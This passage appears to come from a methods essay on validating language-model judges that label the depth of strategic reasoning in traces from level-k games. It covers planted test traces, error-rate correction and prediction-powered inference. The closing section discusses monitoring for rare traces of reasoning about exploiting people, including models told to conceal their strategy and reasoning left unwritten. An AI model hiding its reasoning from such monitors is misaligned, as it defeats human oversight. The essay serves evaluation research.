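The judge that is never right has the higher weighted kappa, so a study should also report exact agreement, the average signed error, and a table of the judge's labels for each level the experts assigned. The table would show that judge B labelled only 15 of the 25 level-1 traces correctly.

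Deep traces may be too rare for such a table. If 1 percent of traces are at level 3, a random sample of 400 will contain about four. To find more, the experts can also read traces that at least one judge placed at level 3, but these will not include level 3 traces that every judge missed. The extra traces belong only in the table by level, since they would distort any estimate of how common level 3 is.

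A judge should also outperform rules that don't use the argument's content. Rao and Callison-Burch scored two such rules. On a set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same rating matched 60.0 percent of the human labels, more than any of their three main language models did. On a set of answers to questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1 percent, and no judge did significantly better. For depth, an equivalent rule would give each trace the most common level for its subject model or for its length.

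### Traces written to a known depth

Experts can misread real traces, so a study also needs traces whose level follows from the way someone wrote them. The writer keeps the argument fixed and changes features that should not affect the label. Here are some invented versions of a level-1 argument from the 11–20 game:

| Feature changed | Trace | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Most people will take the 20. I ask for 19 and collect the bonus." | 1 |
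| Vocabulary | "A level-0 player asks for 20. My level-1 best response is 19." | 1 |
| Length | The first trace, plus the payoff of every other request against 20 | 1 |
| Final action | The first trace, but with a submitted request of 17 | 1 |
| Game | "Most firms will quote 220. I quote 219 and collect the bonus." | 1 |
| Recital added | "In theory, a level-2 player asks for 18, because level-1 players ask for 19. But people here will just take 20, so I ask for 19." | 1 for the level used, 2 for the highest mentioned |

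If a judge labels the fourth trace level 3, it has inferred the level from the action. The disguised game adds 200 to every amount but keeps the bonus at 20, so the best responses don't change.

In real traces, these features tend to occur together. A deep trace is likely to be long and to use level-k terms, so a judge that only counted words might seem competent. The test separates the features by including every combination of them. Four depths and two versions each of vocabulary, length, action and game make 4 × 2⁴ = 64 combinations, and five traces for each make 320. Each version of a feature then appears in half the traces at each depth. Because depths 0 to 3 are equally common, the correct average is 1.5 for either version. A judge that averages 1.5 on the 160 traces in plain words and 1.9 on the 160 that use level-k terms is adding 0.4 of a level for vocabulary.

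Recitals need their own set, because the important figure is how often the judge labels them too high. Some should end in a choice made for no strategic reason, such as picking a favourite number after giving a textbook account of level 2. Under the level-used rule, these count as level 0.

People or simple templates should produce these traces rather than a language model, which may supply exactly the phrases that a judge associates with depth. Another method, which keeps the style natural, is to edit real traces, for example by deleting one step and the number it produced. Two experts should then label each trace without knowing the intended level, and any trace they dispute needs rewriting.

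The researcher can also add some of these traces to the experts' queue, without telling them, to see whether they accept recitals. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested human readers similarly, with 42 traces that each contained one manually verified error. Participants had to locate the error before naming its type, which distinguished those who found it from those who only suspected that something was wrong.

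### How judges have done on planted faults

Two 2026 studies inserted faults into mathematical reasoning and scored judges on finding them. Both tested whether a judge follows the steps of an argument, though neither measured recursion depth.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started from 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. In the first task, judges saw the solution up to that step and said whether the step followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and looked for the fault. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

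| Judge | Faulty step flagged | Correct step flagged | Faulty solution flagged | Correct solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

When given a whole solution, the judges often reported a fault even if there was none. Detection rates alone don't account for these false alarms and would make the two tasks look about equally easy. Even o4-mini, the best at locating the fault, picked the right step in only 68.0 percent of the solutions. All three judges date from 2025.

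A third task is closer to counting levels. Mittal and Arike deleted 10 to 70 percent of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 percent of those steps deleted, the average rating was still about 3. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which saw the full solution and the deleted steps, so the test partly compares judges with another judge. The result still suggests that judges fill in steps the writer left out. A depth judge that did this would give full credit to a trace that jumps from 50 to 22 without mentioning anyone who guesses 33.

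Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) got a much worse result in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They tested a measure that counts a correct answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning. They made several altered versions of 720 correct solutions, using fixed text edits instead of a language model. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer correct.

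| Judge | Original solutions accepted | Accepted with one wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill 8B | 90% | 92% |

The two larger judges became much more likely to reject a solution only when its final answer was wrong. They accepted a wrong answer more readily when the researchers had changed the reasoning to match it. Some of the altered numbers may have been in side calculations that didn't affect the argument, so a reader could fairly ignore them. But Taşaltı and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Sun and colleagues, in which leading models judged up to half of a set of solutions to be flawless when the answers were correct but the reasoning was invalid.

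Mittal and Arike's judges did best when they checked one step against the steps before it, while Taşaltı and colleagues' judges had to approve or reject a long trace as a whole. This contrast favours depth judges that extract or check individual steps, as Zhang and Sarkar's did, over judges that read a trace and return a level. Half of a planted test should also consist of sound traces, because a judge that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

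### Repeat runs and other judges

Running the judge twice on a tenth of the traces shows how many labels change by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 106 of their texts. If the labels from two prompts or two judges differ no more than the labels from two runs of the same judge, the difference is not evidence of an effect of the prompt or the judge.

A validation should also count missing labels. In the measure that Taşaltı and colleagues examined, a judge that uses up its token budget returns no verdict, so a solution can lose its approval even though no judge rejected it. Long traces would be the most likely to lose their labels this way. If one subject model writes longer traces than another, the missing labels could change the comparison between them.

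Comparing judges from different developers can reveal errors particular to one judge. Nakamura and colleagues select texts for human review where models disagree, since models and human coders tend to disagree on the same texts. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the traces on which the judges agree, because errors that the judges share produce no disagreement. As Taşaltı and colleagues point out, two judges that both base their labels on the final answer will agree for the wrong reason.

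### Correcting the results for each subject model

Once the experts have labelled enough traces, their labels give the judge's error rates. Suppose that the question is how many traces are at level 2 or above. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of those traces that the judge puts at level 2 or above. Specificity, q₀, is the share of the remaining traces that it puts below level 2. If the true share is θ, the judge will on average report

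p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

With a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.80 and a true share of 20 percent, the judge finds 17 of the 20 deep traces in every 100 and wrongly adds 16 of the 80 shallow ones. It therefore reports 33 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

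θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.33 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20

Now suppose that a second subject model also has a true share of 20 percent, but writes more plainly, so that the judge's specificity on its traces is 0.95. The judge reports 17 + 4 = 21 percent. Two equal models appear to differ by 12 percentage points, and the error rates have to come from each model's own traces to remove the difference:

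| Specificity used in the correction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge's raw share) | 33% | 21% |
| Each model's own (0.80 and 0.95) | 20% | 20% |
| The average for both (0.875) | 28% | 12% |
| The first model's (0.80) | 20% | 1.5% |

Correcting both models with an average error rate makes the false difference between them larger than in the raw labels. Correcting the second model with the first model's error rate reduces its estimated number of deep traces to almost zero. A study that validates a judge on one subject model and then applies it to a new one risks this second mistake.

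Correcting a full set of levels requires a table of how often the judge assigns each label at each true level, instead of the two error rates. With four levels, that means 12 separate rates for each subject, and the rates for rare levels will be estimated from very few traces. Most studies would do better to correct only one or two thresholds, such as "level 2 or above".

### How much 100 labelled traces can support

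The corrected share inherits the uncertainty of the error rates. For n traces labelled only by the judge, and a labelled set with m₁ deep traces and m₀ shallow ones, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Take the first subject model again, with 3,200 traces for the judge and a random sample of 100 for the experts, 20 of them deep and 80 shallow. The terms in the top line are 0.00007, 0.00128 and 0.00026. Dividing their sum by 0.65² gives 0.0038, so the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 labelled traces, and labelling another million with the judge would hardly help. The table compares this result with other ways of using the same data:

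| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | 33% | 31 to 35% |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 20% | 17 to 23% |
| Corrected, error rates from 1,000 labelled traces | 20% | 16 to 24% |
| Corrected, error rates from 100 labelled traces | 20% | 8 to 32% |
| The 100 expert labels alone | 20% | 12 to 28% |
| Prediction-powered inference, 100 labelled traces | 20% | 13 to 27% |

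The judge's raw labels give the narrowest interval, but it does not contain the true share. With only 100 labelled traces, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. At a true share of 20 percent, and assuming equal sensitivity and specificity, this kind of correction improves on the expert labels alone only if both are above about 0.89. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies, none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

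The last row uses a different method. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's share over all traces and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. If the judge puts 33 of the 100 labelled traces at level 2 or above and the experts put 20 there, the method subtracts 13 points from the judge's overall share. A refined version, which the table uses, gives the judge's labels a weight λ:

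θ = (experts' share in the labelled set) + λ × (judge's share in the other traces − judge's share in the labelled set)

With the best weight here, about 0.46, the judge makes the 100 expert labels as precise as about 142 expert labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on several real data sets. In every one, treating a model's predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true value. The method also works for averages, so it can correct a mean level directly.

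Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. But prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled traces are a random sample of the traces under study. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if deep traces are more common in the labelled set than in the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Neither assumption holds when the labelled traces come from one subject model and the traces under study come from another whose style changes the judge's error rates.

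These checks are necessary even when kappa is high. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges scoring on an ordered scale, tests on the raw scores produced false positives most often when weighted kappa was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error. Suppose two subject models reason equally deeply, but the judge rates one of them 0.1 of a level higher. With 3,200 traces each and a standard deviation of 0.8, that gap is five standard errors. Arawjo's software uses prediction-powered inference to correct for such bias and requires at least 15 human labels to report results.

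### Tests for replacing a human coder

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the judge can replace one of the expert coders. It needs at least three coders and 50 to 100 items. The test sets one coder aside and compares how well that coder and the judge match the remaining coders on each item. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the coder, and the share on which the coder does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the coder if its share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus ε, an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The test repeats this for each coder, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

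A judge may fail this test only because the sample is small. For example, suppose the judge does better than coder C on 15 of 100 traces, C does better on 15, and they tie on 70. Each does at least as well as the other on 85 traces, so both shares are 0.85. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is 0.036. If the other two coders give the same figures, the judge fails, because running three tests lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to 0.027. With 200 traces in the same proportions, it would pass.

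The test requires the same coders to label every item, which is hard to arrange for long traces. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by up to 10 percent. If three people reach an alpha of 0.60, it may fall as low as 0.56 when the judge replaces one of them.

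Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets and found that about 100 items were often enough to test a judge. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used the best of five prompting methods. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on promises or toxicity is no evidence that a judge can label levels of reasoning depth.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. That is a low threshold for reasoning depth, because a judge that replaces a nearly random coder may be nearly random itself. A judge can also pass on a mixed sample while labeling one subject model poorly, so a depth study should run the test separately for each model.

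### When the experts are wrong

All these tools use human labels as the standard, either directly or through agreement among the coders. Suppose that 20 of 100 traces use level-2 reasoning and another 10 only recite it. The codebook asks for the level used, but the experts label all 30 as level 2. A judge that follows the codebook correctly labels only 20 as level 2. Measured against the experts' labels, its sensitivity is 20/30, or 0.67, and its specificity is 1. Correcting for these rates changes the judge's accurate estimate of 20 percent to 0.20/0.67 = 30 percent. Having the experts label more traces the same way would narrow the interval around 30 percent without bringing the estimate closer to 20.

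| Tool | What it assumes | Effect of the experts' mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test and AltRA-Test | What the coders share is the right target | A judge that accepts recitals can pass, and one that rejects them can fail |
| Sets of defensible labels | Coders list the labels that the text supports | Level 2 counts as defensible for a recital |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | Error rates are the same in labelled and new traces | The estimate approaches 30% |
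| Prediction-powered inference | The labelled traces are a random sample | The estimate approaches 30% |

Only the traces of known depth can reveal this mistake, because their labels do not come from the experts' reading. If the experts accept many of the planted recitals, they need retraining and the real traces need new labels before anyone calculates an error rate. If the experts and the judge both do well on the planted traces, real recitals may still be harder to recognise than invented ones.

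### How strict the standard should be

Ranking subject models by depth is the least demanding use. An error that raises every model's average equally leaves the order unchanged, so the study mainly has to show that the errors don't differ between subjects, or correct for them if they do. But with 100 labelled traces for each of the two models above, the difference between their corrected shares has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, so a gap of 10 points would not establish which model reasons more deeply. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on exam questions, with correct labels for 5 percent of the data. On one set of science questions, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.77, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89. Depth labels have no answer key, so a ranking by depth would probably be less certain.

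A claim about absolute depth, such as "20 percent of this model's traces reach level 2", also requires the judge to assign the correct levels. Judge A, which put every trace one level too high, would rank models perfectly but get every such claim wrong. Anyone reporting such a claim has to give the counting rule, the level at which numbering starts and the corrected share with its interval. They should also give the range of possible shares, depending on how the disputed traces are labeled. The judge should have passed the planted test at every level the claim mentions.

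Safety claims are usually about rare cases, and average agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge detects them. Suppose that 1 percent of traces contain deep reasoning about how to exploit someone, and that a judge detects these traces with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 5.8 percent of all traces, and only about one in seven of those is a real case. The false positives may be acceptable if people read every flagged trace. The 15 percent of real cases that the judge misses are more serious, because nobody reads them.

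A claim that a model does not reason deeply about other minds needs a much lower miss rate, and establishing one takes many planted traces of deep reasoning. If a judge finds all of 60 planted traces, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires finding all of about 300. The planted traces should include some in plain words, some with the deep step buried in a long calculation, and some from models that researchers have told to conceal their strategy. Even then, the judge would miss deep reasoning that a model doesn't write down, so a safety claim also needs tests in which deeper reasoning would improve the model's results and show in its actions.
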